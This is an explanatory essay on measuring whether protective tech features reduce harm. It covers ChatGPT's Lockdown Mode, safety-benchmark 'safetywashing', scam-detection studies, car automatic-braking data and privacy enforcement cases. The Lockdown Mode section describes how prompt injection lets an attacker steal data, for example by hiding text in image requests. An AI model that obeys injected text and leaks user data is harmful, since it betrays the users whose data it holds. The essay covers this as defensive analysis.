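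OpenAI's Private Safety Processing falls between these designs, since the customer gets the full alert but OpenAI still learns its category and severity.

The objection still partly applies to Scam Alert. Once phones have a model that reads messages, a government that wants them to report users needs to demand fewer changes. A public log would reveal a change of model but could not prevent it. Companies also voluntarily change what their systems look for, as Meta did when it extended face matching from celebrities in scam ads to people suspected of violence or child exploitation. The strongest safeguards on Scam Alert are therefore that people can leave it off and that it has no automatic way to report them.

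### Lockdown Mode and what it takes away

A company can avoid some of these problems by removing a capability instead of adding a detector. OpenAI did this with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that makes it harder for an attacker to steal information through ChatGPT. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the setting for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June.

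The setting targets data theft through prompt injection. Willison (2026) explains that such theft needs three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send the data out. Removing any one of them stops the theft. Most people want ChatGPT to read their files and use outside material, so the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to give up.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads saved copies of web pages instead of visiting the live sites. It cannot fetch images from the web, because a request for an image can carry stolen text in its address. Agent mode is off, and so is deep research, which produces long reports from many sources. ChatGPT also cannot download files for analysis.

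Willison likes that these are fixed rules. Meta's Sentinel has to assess whether each action by Muse is safe, and a clever attacker might get an unsafe one past it. A rule that blocks every live web request needs no case-by-case assessment. Outsiders can also test it more easily, by checking whether a request gets out.

The protection is incomplete. OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that a malicious instruction in an uploaded file could still make an answer wrong, and that data could still escape through connected apps or new techniques. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* says that the security company Check Point reported a gap in the mode in November and that OpenAI has since fixed it.

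Lockdown Mode restricts less than its name might suggest. It reduces what an outsider can steal, but not the data OpenAI itself holds. ChatGPT's memory keeps working, and OpenAI may still use conversations for training if the user's other settings allow it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps its internet access. In workspaces managed by an organisation, administrators must decide which apps remain available.

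The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* concludes that Lockdown Mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. On personal accounts, users also lose its finance and shopping-agent features, and search results may be out of date. OpenAI says most people do not need the mode, which it designed for those with sensitive data or a higher risk of attack.

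Willison concludes that ChatGPT's normal settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data. OpenAI comes close to admitting this. It labels some features that use the internet "Elevated Risk" because the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address the dangers.

Users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, which makes it more practical for someone who uses ChatGPT both to review confidential contracts and to plan a holiday. They then have to keep the contracts out of the unprotected chat. Because the mode does not limit memory, they may also have to check what ChatGPT remembers about the contracts.

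## How to measure whether the extra capability reduces harm

Lockdown Mode protects people by removing capabilities, but most protective features add them. To find out whether an added capability makes people safer, researchers need a measure of safety that doesn't rise just because the system has become more capable. They also need to compare the feature with a less capable design. Much of the early work was on developing such a measure, and it concerned AI models, not finished products.

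### A statistical test for safetywashing

Researchers usually test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, examines whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. It has the same title as Scholl's post but tests the accusation with statistics.

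They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the scores on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This combination explained about 71% of the variation, because models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. A model's capability score is its result on this combination. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

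The researchers then ran the models on each safety benchmark, arranged the scores so that higher always meant safer, and calculated each benchmark's Spearman correlation with the capability score. This correlation compares rankings, and is 100% if the models rank in the same order on both scores, around zero if the two orders are unrelated, and −100% if one order is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
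|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
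| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the benchmarks in the first four rows look much like capability benchmarks themselves. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied were strongly correlated with general capability.

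The scoring formula alone can create this link. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of two parts, and lower is better:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. Another is right 90% of the time but assigns 99% confidence to every answer. It is overconfident, yet it has a better (lower) score of about 0.10. Across the language models in the study, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based only on the first part.

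### Why a real safety gain can still follow capability

A high correlation with general capability shows that a benchmark does not isolate safety, but a higher score may still reflect a real safety gain. If a more capable model repeats fewer medical myths, its users are better off, whatever caused the improvement. A company can fairly report that improvement, but presenting a higher TruthfulQA score as the result of special safety work would be safetywashing if a bigger model would have achieved it anyway.

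Ren and colleagues accept that more capable models will probably handle problems like this better, and they conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that greater scale won't solve. That is sensible advice for allocating research money, but it is less helpful to someone using a model today, who needs protection before a better one is available.

The correlations also show why one improved score can't establish that a model is safer overall. The same growth in capability that raised TruthfulQA scores also gave models more knowledge useful for weapons and was associated with more sycophancy. A company that reports only the higher TruthfulQA score leaves out part of its upgrade's effect.

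Ren and colleagues stress that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good either. A test that scored models by coin flips would have almost no correlation with capability and would measure nothing. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing a single model with and without a safety method, but Ren and colleagues doubt that norms like this one last once a benchmark becomes popular. They point out that Google DeepMind reported one part of the bias benchmark BBQ as a safety result, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison and it had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

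### Follow-up studies in 2025 and 2026

The models in the 2024 study are now old, but later work has found similar problems in newer ones. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Benchmarks that claimed to measure the same kind of safety often ranked the models differently. Ethics and bias benchmarks tended to agree more with capability benchmarks than with one another. The findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

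The accuracy score on BBQ, a bias benchmark, also tracks reasoning. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. The accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

Safety depends on the task, the user and the setting, so Desai and colleagues do not treat weak agreement between safety benchmarks as proof of bad design. One pair of measures also showed, as its designers intended, that models better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones. A refusal rate therefore means little without the rate at which the model accepts harmless requests.

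*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an even simpler fault in R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores higher than five of the 21 real models in the comparison. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are right. The program catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its answers are right because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so its F1 is 0.69.

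The correlation between safety scores and capability also depended on the scoring method. F1 had a 76% correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model correctly recognised had only a 16% correlation. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, counts a harmful task as safely handled even if the model tried to do it and failed. The small Llama-3.1-8B ranked first on it, perhaps partly because it wasn't capable enough to finish the tasks.

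Small samples add to the uncertainty. With seven models, Wang and colleagues saw an apparently strong trade-off between two kinds of safety, with a correlation of −64%, but it disappeared with 18 models. The highest correlations in the 2024 study are unlikely to be due to chance, but with 26 models, the difference between correlations of 30% and 45% means little.

Other researchers have built on the 2024 work. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) grouped benchmark contents by meaning to find overlaps and gaps. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the original code and data to choose its safety tests, then merged three jailbreak tests that ranked models similarly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, argues that the field has overlooked decades of methods from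 safety engineering. Those methods are especially relevant to products, where the aim is to reduce harm to people rather than improve a model's score.

### No feature, the narrow version and the wide version

To judge a protective feature, researchers need to compare the harm that occurs with no feature, with the narrow version, and with the wide version that the company wants to launch. The wide version is justified if, compared with the narrow one, it prevents more additional harm than it causes.

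Suppose a feature has 1,000,000 users and aims to protect them from fraud. These numbers are invented:

| | No feature | Narrow version | Wide version |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who suffer the original harm | 2,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| People who suffer a new harm | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

The wide version reduces the number of people harmed from 2,000 to 1,100, and the company could truthfully announce that it had cut fraud by 60%. But compared with the narrow version, it saves 200 more people from fraud and harms 300 others, so 100 more people are harmed overall. This difference wouldn't show up in a study that left out the narrow version.

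The result can change if the harms differ in severity. If losing money to fraud is twice as bad as the new harm, for example a wrongly blocked account, each fraud counts as two. The narrow version then has a harm score of 2,000 and the wide version 1,900, so the wide version does less harm. The two versions are equal when fraud is 1.5 times as bad as the new harm.

People will disagree about how much weight to give each harm. A company should therefore publish the unweighted number of people who suffer each one, so that others can apply their own weights.

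Counting bystanders can also change the result. If 250 of the 300 new victims are bystanders, a company that counts only its users will find 850 people harmed by the wide version and prefer it to the narrow one, but counting everyone reverses the choice. Even when the wide version harms fewer people in total, it may be unfair to protect users by harming people who get no benefit and had no say. The total can't settle whether it is fair, but the study should at least report harm to users and bystanders separately.

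Convenience or accessibility can still be a good reason to build the wide version, but neither is evidence that it reduces fraud.

### An example from car safety

Car safety researchers have made this kind of comparison for automatic braking. A narrow system warns the driver of a likely collision with the car ahead, while a wider one also applies the brakes. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) compared cars that had either system with cars of the same models whose buyers had not chosen it. The study used police-reported crashes in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014 and adjusted for other factors that affect crash risk.

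| Change compared with cars without the system | Warning only | Warning and braking |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in which the car hit the one ahead | −27% | −50% |
| Those that caused injuries | −20% | −56% |
| Those that injured third parties | −18% | −59% |
| Crashes in which another car hit it from behind | −13% | +20% |

The extra capability prevented many more of the crashes it was designed to prevent, and third parties benefited as well as drivers. But it also seems to have caused a new harm, probably because some cars braked too suddenly for the driver behind.

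Suppose that, without either system, a group of cars would hit the car ahead 100 times and be hit from behind 100 times. Warnings alone would reduce the total from 200 crashes to 160, while warnings with automatic braking would reduce it only to 170. Under this assumption, adding braking leads to ten more crashes than warnings alone, though it may still lead to fewer injuries. The added crashes from behind should also become less common as more of the cars behind get automatic braking.

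The comparison is imperfect because people who pay extra for a safety system may be more careful drivers. That could help explain why cars with only a warning were hit from behind less often, but the warning may also lead drivers to brake earlier and more gently.

PARTS, a partnership of car makers and the US government, has since found a similar benefit from automatic braking in a much larger study. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) reports that the feature reduced crashes into the car ahead by 49%, and those with moderate or worse injuries by 55%.

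PARTS did not know how far each car had been driven, so it used the number of times cars were hit from behind as a substitute. If cars without automatic braking hit the car ahead 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it do so 51 times, the estimated reduction is 49%. This estimate is accurate only if automatic braking does not change how often cars are hit from behind. If it still increases those crashes by 20%, as Cicchino found for early systems, the true reduction is closer to 39%. PARTS cites research using mileage that supports its method, and newer systems may not have this effect. Still, researchers should check that the feature does not change the outcome they use as a baseline.

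In the same study, more capability did not always bring more protection. Systems that only warned drivers when they left their lane had no clear effect on crashes in which a single car left the road. Adding software that steers the car back reduced these crashes by about 5%. Cars that could also keep themselves in the centre of the lane had about 4% fewer, so the extra capability brought no detectable improvement. For moderate or worse injuries, the two reductions were 9% and 11%, also too close to tell apart.

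### How to get the numbers for an AI feature

The most reliable method is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which version. *ShieldUp!* (2025) randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to play a game that teaches them to spot scams, look at existing awareness videos and tips, or play an unrelated game. The researchers tested everyone before and after, and again 21 days later. The second group let them check whether the new game worked better than what people could already get. But the test measured how well people recognised scams, not whether they lost less money.

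Detecting a change in a rare harm requires a very large trial. In the invented example, the original harm affects 1,000 users in a million with the narrow version and 800 with the wide one. A trial would need about 350,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Total harm differs by less, 1,000 per million with the narrow version and 1,100 with the wide one, so detecting that difference would take about 1.6 million people in each group. WhatsApp and ChatGPT have enough users for this, but an outside researcher usually can't run such a trial without the company's help.

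It may be wrong to withhold protection from people in danger to create a control group. The company could instead give everyone at least the narrow version and randomly offer some people the wide one. Comparing the two groups would show whether the extra capability helps. It would not measure the benefit over having no feature, but that question is less important.

With an opt-in feature, researchers should compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't. People who turn on a scam warning may be more cautious to begin with, so comparing them with people who leave it off would make the warning look more effective than it is. In the car study, PARTS knew which cars had lane-keeping software but not which drivers had switched it off, so its figures may understate how well the software works when in use.

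Sometimes a company cannot randomise individual users. If it blocks an advertiser for half of its users, the scammer may aim more ads at the other half, which would make the feature look better than it is. It can help to stagger the rollout by launching the feature in different regions at different times, ideally in random order, and comparing regions that have it with those that don't yet. If fraud falls from 100 cases to 80 in regions with the feature and from 100 to 90 in those without it, the estimated reduction from the feature is 10 cases, not 20. The regions should be far enough apart that scammers are unlikely to move from one to another.

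Many companies already launch features in stages, but they usually choose the order by language, law or cost. Choosing the order at random, where the law allows, would cost little and produce much better evidence of whether a feature reduces harm.

Laboratory tests are useful before a launch but can overstate the benefit. *Evidence for the Crash Avoidance Effectiveness of Intelligent and Connected Vehicle Technologies*, a review of earlier research, reports that the benefit of automatic braking was 40% to 72% in simulations and 27% to 46% in studies of real crashes. Simulations are not always too optimistic, since the more recent figure of 49% from PARTS falls within the simulated range. But they often leave out how people use a system, which is also a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's tests of safety summaries on simulated conversations.

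Outsiders also need access to the records. PARTS is a good model for this. Nine rival car makers gave equipment records for 98 million vehicles to MITRE, an independent non-profit, which matched them with police reports from 16 states. To protect the companies, PARTS required each category of vehicle to include models from at least three makers.

AI companies could do something similar with banks to measure fraud losses. Matching named users with their bank records would create a new privacy risk, but a randomised trial can reduce it. The researchers could give a bank the list of people in each group, without saying which group had the feature, and receive only each group's total losses. The bank would still learn who uses the service.

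A study that ends soon after launch can miss function creep. The company should record at the start what data the feature reads, how long it keeps the data, who receives it, and what the software can look for. An outside auditor could check this record against the logs after six months, and then every year. Researchers have used test accounts with invented details to check what assistants remember, and auditors could do the same to see whether those details turn up in advertising or other products. If the feature has acquired a new purpose, the company should repeat the original comparison, because its results do not apply to the new purpose.

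### Why detection counts and user reports mislead

Companies often publish the number of threats a feature has detected, which is easy to count but a poor measure of harm. Suppose a filter catches 8,000 of 10,000 scams one year and 12,000 of 20,000 the next. Detections have risen by 50%, but the number of scams that reach users has quadrupled, from 2,000 to 8,000. The count can also rise because the filter has started to flag more legitimate messages by mistake.

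An AI system that can detect a harm may still fail to protect users from it. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. When asked directly, the agents identified 97% of the scam sites. But when they had a task to complete, they stopped and reported a problem in only 75% of cases. When asked about the sites that had fooled them, they identified 95%. The instructions differed between the two tests, so the agents may not have noticed the danger while they were working.

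The researchers added a sentence to the user's request warning that some websites may be scams and telling the agent to check before paying or sharing details. In tests of three models, this reduced successful deception by 24 percentage points and the completion of tasks on honest sites by three points. The reminder gave the agents no new data or powers, so it would make a good narrow version to compare with a more elaborate scam detector.

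Studies of warnings for people can also stop before the harm occurs. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) tested spoken warnings during simulated scam calls, but only up to the point where the caller asks the person to press a key. The researchers had good ethical reasons not to collect anyone's bank details, but they acknowledge that their results cannot show whether the warnings would stop people from giving those details away later in a call.

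User reports can rise while harm falls. *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud* (Bird and Mazer, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 27,162 mobile money users in Uganda, some of whom played an audio game to practise responding to scams. According to GASA's *What Uganda’s IVR Trial Shows About Practice-Based Scam Prevention*, 5.7% of trained users said they had lost money to fraud in the previous six months, compared with 7.1% of the others. Yet the trained users filed 67% more fraud complaints with the regulator.

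The people who received the training had probably become better at recognising fraud and knew where to report it. Anyone who judged the training by complaints alone would have concluded that it made fraud worse. Bird and Mazer could distinguish more reporting from more fraud because they measured losses separately from complaints and had an untrained group for comparison. Meta's 22% fall in reports of celebrity scam ads is weak evidence of reduced harm because the number of reports also depends on whether people recognise scams and know where to report them.

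## What regulators require and what they have been able to prove

A trial like the one in Uganda can show whether a measure saves people money, but the law rarely requires a company to run one before calling a feature protective. Privacy and consumer laws mostly concern whether the company needs the data, was honest about using it, and had people's consent. Regulators have won large settlements over hidden data uses and missing consent, but they have established much less about how well the protective features worked.

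### What the legal tests can catch

European data protection law comes closest to requiring a comparison between a feature and a narrower version of it. Under the GDPR and its UK counterpart, a company can often use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and people's rights do not outweigh it. Processing is necessary only if no less intrusive method would reasonably achieve the aim just as effectively. Identifying people by their faces falls under a stricter rule and usually requires their explicit consent.

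If a feature is likely to put people at high risk, the company must also complete an impact assessment before launch. The company must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. The assessment can catch problems early, but the company writes it and does not have to publish it.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) applied the necessity test in February 2024, when it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to check the attendance of more than 2,000 staff. Serco had not shown why it couldn't use ID cards or fobs instead. Because these less intrusive methods were available, the ICO did not have to prove that anyone had misused the data.

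The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, which are statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Companies must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, a requirement lawyers call substantiation. A claim that a feature "cuts impersonation by 40%" needs evidence, while a promise of "peace of mind" may be too vague to test. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

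Some states have separate laws on biometric data. Illinois requires a company that collects scans of people's faces to tell them so in writing, state why and for how long, and get their written permission. People can sue a company that doesn't comply. Texas also requires notice and consent, but only its attorney general can enforce the law.

| Test | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
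| Necessity and data minimisation | A wide design when a narrow one would work as well | A wide design that works only slightly better |
| Purpose limitation | Reuse of data for an incompatible purpose | Reuse under a purpose vague enough to cover it |
| Impact assessment | Risks the company had not considered | Risks the company considered but underestimated |
| Deception | False or incomplete statements | Harmful uses that the company disclosed |
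| Substantiation | Specific claims without evidence | Vague claims |
| Unfairness | Injuries that outweigh the benefits | Harms that nobody has recorded |
| Biometric consent | Face templates made without permission | Useless features that people agreed to |

The necessity test also covers effectiveness to some extent, because a feature that does not reduce the harm cannot be necessary for reducing it.

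### The necessity test applied to a photo alert

Suppose a social network wants to alert users when someone else uses their face in a profile picture, much as Facebook did. To use invented numbers, say people upload 5 million new profile pictures a month, and 1,000 of those pictures impersonate a user who has asked for alerts.

The company must first state a purpose specific enough to test, such as finding accounts that impersonate users who have asked for alerts. It must then compare the designs that could achieve that purpose.

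| Design | Pictures in which the software analyses faces | Impersonators found |
|---|---|---|
| Look for copies of the user's own pictures | 0 | 600 |
| Match faces only if the new account also has a similar name | 100,000 | 780 |
| Match faces in every new profile picture | 5,000,000 | 800 |

Looking for copies is the least intrusive design, but it misses 180 impersonators that the second design would find, so the company can argue that some face matching is necessary. The third design finds only 20 more than the second and has to analyse another 4.9 million pictures, or 245,000 for each extra impersonator.

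Read literally, the necessity test allows the third design because the second is slightly less effective. A regulator would probably still object that the intrusion is out of proportion to the benefit. Reasonable people could disagree about where to draw the line, but these figures would at least focus their disagreement on whether the benefit justifies the intrusion.

If the company chooses the second design, data minimisation requires it to keep templates only for users who asked for alerts and to delete the other face data after each comparison. Purpose limitation would stop it from later using the templates to suggest friends, unless users gave new consent.

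Bystanders are the hardest part because, unlike the users who want alerts, the people in the other 100,000 pictures have not consented. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, describes a similar case in its guidelines on video devices. A hotel uses face recognition to greet VIPs who have agreed to it. The board concluded that this would be unlawful unless every other guest whose face the system checks had also consented.

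The photo alert could therefore pass the necessity test and still be illegal, unless a specific law permitted it. Meta's celebrity matching in Europe may have the same problem, because the public figure opts in but other people in the advertisement do not.

### Phone numbers given for security and used for advertising

In several of the strongest cases against companies, the protective purpose was real but not the only one. Facebook asked users for a phone number to text them a security code when they logged in. In July 2019 the Department of Justice (2019), working with the FTC, alleged that Facebook also used these numbers to target advertisements.

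Facebook had promoted the codes as a way to take "more control over protecting their account from unauthorized access". From November 2015 to March 2018, the sign-up screen in its mobile app did not mention advertising, and neither did a later version on its website. A help page gave three reasons for adding a number, including account security but not advertising. In 2018, researchers at Northeastern and Princeton universities uncovered Facebook's use of these numbers for advertising, according to Gizmodo's *FTC to Accuse Facebook of Using 2FA Numbers for Ads* (2019).

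The charge rested on the argument that people would have wanted to know about the advertising before deciding whether to use the codes, even if the codes did protect accounts. From May 2018 they could instead have used an authentication app, which produces codes without giving Facebook a phone number. Hiding the advertising use may therefore have steered people away from the app, which offered the same protection. Once that use became public, it also gave people a reason to avoid a useful security measure.

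Between May 2013 and September 2019, Twitter also asked users for phone numbers and email addresses with prompts such as "Safeguard your account", The Record reported. Twitter then let advertisers match these details with data they already had or had bought from data brokers. The FTC announced in 2022 that more than 140 million people had provided their details for security, and that Twitter would pay $150 million.

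The settlement also required Twitter to tell users what it had done and to let them secure their accounts with an app or a physical key, so they could protect their accounts without giving Twitter a phone number.

The size of these penalties depended on the companies' histories. Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Agrees to Pay $150 Million to Settle FTC Data Probe* (2022) explains that the FTC cannot fine a company for a first violation. Twitter could be fined because it had broken a 2011 order about privacy and security. Facebook paid $5 billion, then the largest privacy penalty in the world, because it had allegedly broken a 2012 order. Much of that case concerned app developers' access to users' data. The charge about phone numbers concerned a new violation, so it would not have led to an FTC fine by itself.

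The FTC explains that under its settlement, Facebook can no longer target advertisements using phone numbers it obtained for security. But neither case went to trial. Facebook agreed to the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) to resolve the claims, which remain well-documented allegations rather than court findings.

### The Onavo Protect app

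The facts are better established in an Australian case because the companies admitted them. Facebook bought Onavo, a mobile analytics company, in 2013. Its free app, Onavo Protect, provided a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a phone's internet traffic through an encrypted connection. Its app store listings included the promise that it "Helps Keep You and Your Data Safe".

The connection led to Onavo's servers, so the capability that protected users' traffic from others also let Onavo observe it. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Meta Platforms Inc* (2023), Onavo and another subsidiary, Facebook Israel, collected the addresses of the web pages people visited and data on which apps they had installed, how long they used them and what they did in them. Meta used anonymised and combined data for advertising, product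 development and commercial strategy.

Internal documents described the app as "a business intelligence tool" that gave the company a sample of users about whom it was "able to know nearly everything they are doing on their mobile device". Such documents are the best evidence of a second purpose, and critics in Congress have asked Ring for similar records.

Onavo had disclosed the other uses, but only in documents that few people would read. To learn that Meta would receive the data, a user had to download the app, open 12 pages of terms, and then follow a link to a 10-page privacy policy. The judge, Wendy Abraham, held that these disclosures did not correct the impression the listings gave. She also accepted the regulator's point that people who download a privacy app are likely to care about their privacy, which made the misleading description more serious.

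The two subsidiaries each had to pay A$10 million. The theoretical maximum was more than A$145 billion, because each time an Australian read the listing counted as a separate violation, but Abraham considered that figure too large to be useful. Australians had installed the app about 271,000 times, so the two penalties together came to roughly A$74 per installation.

The parties in the case agreed that the listings were not deliberately misleading, and the court dismissed the claim against Meta itself. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) said the dismissal followed settlement talks and information about Meta's role. The court did not have to decide how much protection the VPN provided, because an app can encrypt traffic as promised and still mislead people about what its owner does with the data.

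### Facebook's face recognition cases

Facebook has also settled three major cases about face recognition in the United States. They all concerned notice or consent.

| Case | What Facebook allegedly did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US government, 2019 | Implied that face recognition was off until people turned it on, although it was on by default for about 60 million users | One of several charges in the $5 billion settlement |
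| Illinois class action | Created face templates without the written notice and permission that state law requires | $650 million settlement, approved in 2021 |
| Texas attorney general | Captured face data without informing people and getting their consent | $1.4 billion settlement in 2024 |

The federal charge was narrow. It concerned people who still had Facebook's old tag suggestions setting, which was on by default, while the company's new policy described face recognition as something it used "If you have it turned on". In early 2018 Facebook began moving people to a new face recognition setting, but only after showing them a notice three times. The Department of Justice counted about 30 million Americans who had not seen the notice often enough, and another 30 million people who joined after April 2018. Both groups had the old setting.

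Only people with the new setting could receive the photo notices and impersonation alerts. The 60 million users in the federal charge had therefore never received these protective features, and whether they worked was irrelevant to those users' case.

The government did not accuse Facebook of deceiving the users it had moved to the new setting. Its complaint described Facebook as importing each user's "previous privacy choice", which is generous because many of those users had probably never opened the old setting. The settlement did require Facebook to explain clearly how it uses face recognition, and to get express consent before using people's face data in a materially different way.

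The Illinois lawsuit began in 2015, two years before Facebook launched the photo notices, and both state cases focused on tag suggestions. Neither state's notice and consent rules depended on how useful a feature was, so an effective impersonation alert would have been no defence, and a company that gets a valid signature can offer an alert that never detects an impersonator.

Claims that a company took biometric data without permission are easier to prove than claims that a safety feature failed to protect people. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue under the state's biometric law without showing any injury beyond the violation itself. Their lawyers must show that the company made a biometric template without permission, and they can do so from the company's own records. To prove that an impersonation alert did not work, they would need figures on how many impersonators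 it missed, which the company may never have collected.

### Rite Aid and the duty to test

The FTC came closer to judging performance in its case against Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition to check customers against a watchlist of people it suspected of having shoplifted or caused other trouble in its stores. The software alerted staff when it found a match.

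In December 2023 the FTC alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed innocent customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. The software sometimes matched a customer with an entry from a store thousands of miles away. False matches were more likely in areas where the largest group of residents was Black or Asian than in areas where it was white.

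The FTC said Rite Aid had not tested the technology's accuracy before using it, asked its two suppliers for test results, or kept track of false matches. One supplier had warned that poor photographs would make an entry useless. According to the FTC's guidance for businesses on the case, Rite Aid responded by setting quality standards, then regularly ignored them.

Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. The company rejected the allegations and described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores, in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Rite Aid Banned from Facial Recognition Tech Use For 5 Years* (2023). The FTC said the system was used in hundreds of stores. Fortune (2023) reported that Rite Aid had dropped the system after a Reuters investigation.

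The FTC argued that Rite Aid had exposed customers to foreseeable injuries without taking reasonable precautions. Preventing theft is a legitimate aim, and the FTC did not have to show that Rite Aid's system prevented no theft. A company can defend a risky practice by showing that its benefits outweigh the injuries, but this is difficult if the company has not counted its mistakes.

The FTC challenged safety claims more directly in 2024, when it accused Evolv Technologies of overstating how well its AI security scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv's claims were specific enough to check against the scanners' performance, while Facebook's 2017 promise to help people "better manage their identity" would have been much harder to disprove.

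### When a safety purpose makes a system legal

Under some laws, a system's stated purpose determines whether a company may use it. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer might therefore be tempted to relabel a morale-monitoring system as a safety tool.

The European Commission tried to prevent this in guidelines published that month. It interprets "safety" as protecting life and health, which excludes protecting property from theft or fraud. The system must be strictly necessary for the safety purpose, regardless of what the employer says it needs, and the employer must consider less intrusive alternatives. The employer may not use the data for anything else.

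| Use | Position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Monitoring employees' general stress levels | Banned |
| Detecting burnout or depression at work | Banned |
| Detecting stress that could cause an accident with dangerous machinery | Allowed if strictly necessary, but not for judging performance |
| Detecting a driver's fatigue | Outside the ban, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Watching shop customers for signs of a robbery | Outside the ban, if the system does not track employees and has sufficient safeguards |
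| Inferring emotions from the content of written text | Outside the ban, because text is not biometric data |

These rules apply the idea of a narrow version more directly than most laws do, but the exclusion for text leaves a large gap. A school chatbot that infers despair from a student's voice or typing rhythm is banned unless it qualifies for the exception. One that infers despair from what the student writes is outside the ban, although it may reveal just as much about the student. Data protection law still applies to the text-based system.

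The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the guidelines are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the exception means, so a company could argue in court for a broader reading.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 without reversing any rules already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes. The ban on emotion recognition in some settings therefore still applies. In others, such as customer service, emotion recognition is legal but classified as high-risk, and the amendments postponed the duties on such systems by 16 months, to December 2027.

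The amendments also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans are due to apply from 2 December 2026, and the 2025 guidelines do not cover them, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out. The bans can apply to a general image generator if such misuse is foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. Providers will therefore need evidence that their safeguards work, which few of the other laws require.

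Calling a system a safety feature can also bring extra duties. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, can count as high-risk under the AI Act. As amended, the Act makes this depend on whether the provider intends the system to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and excludes systems meant only for convenience or user assistance. A provider might want to advertise a system as a safety feature but describe it as a convenience in its legal filings. The Act limits this by treating promotional material as evidence of the intended purpose.

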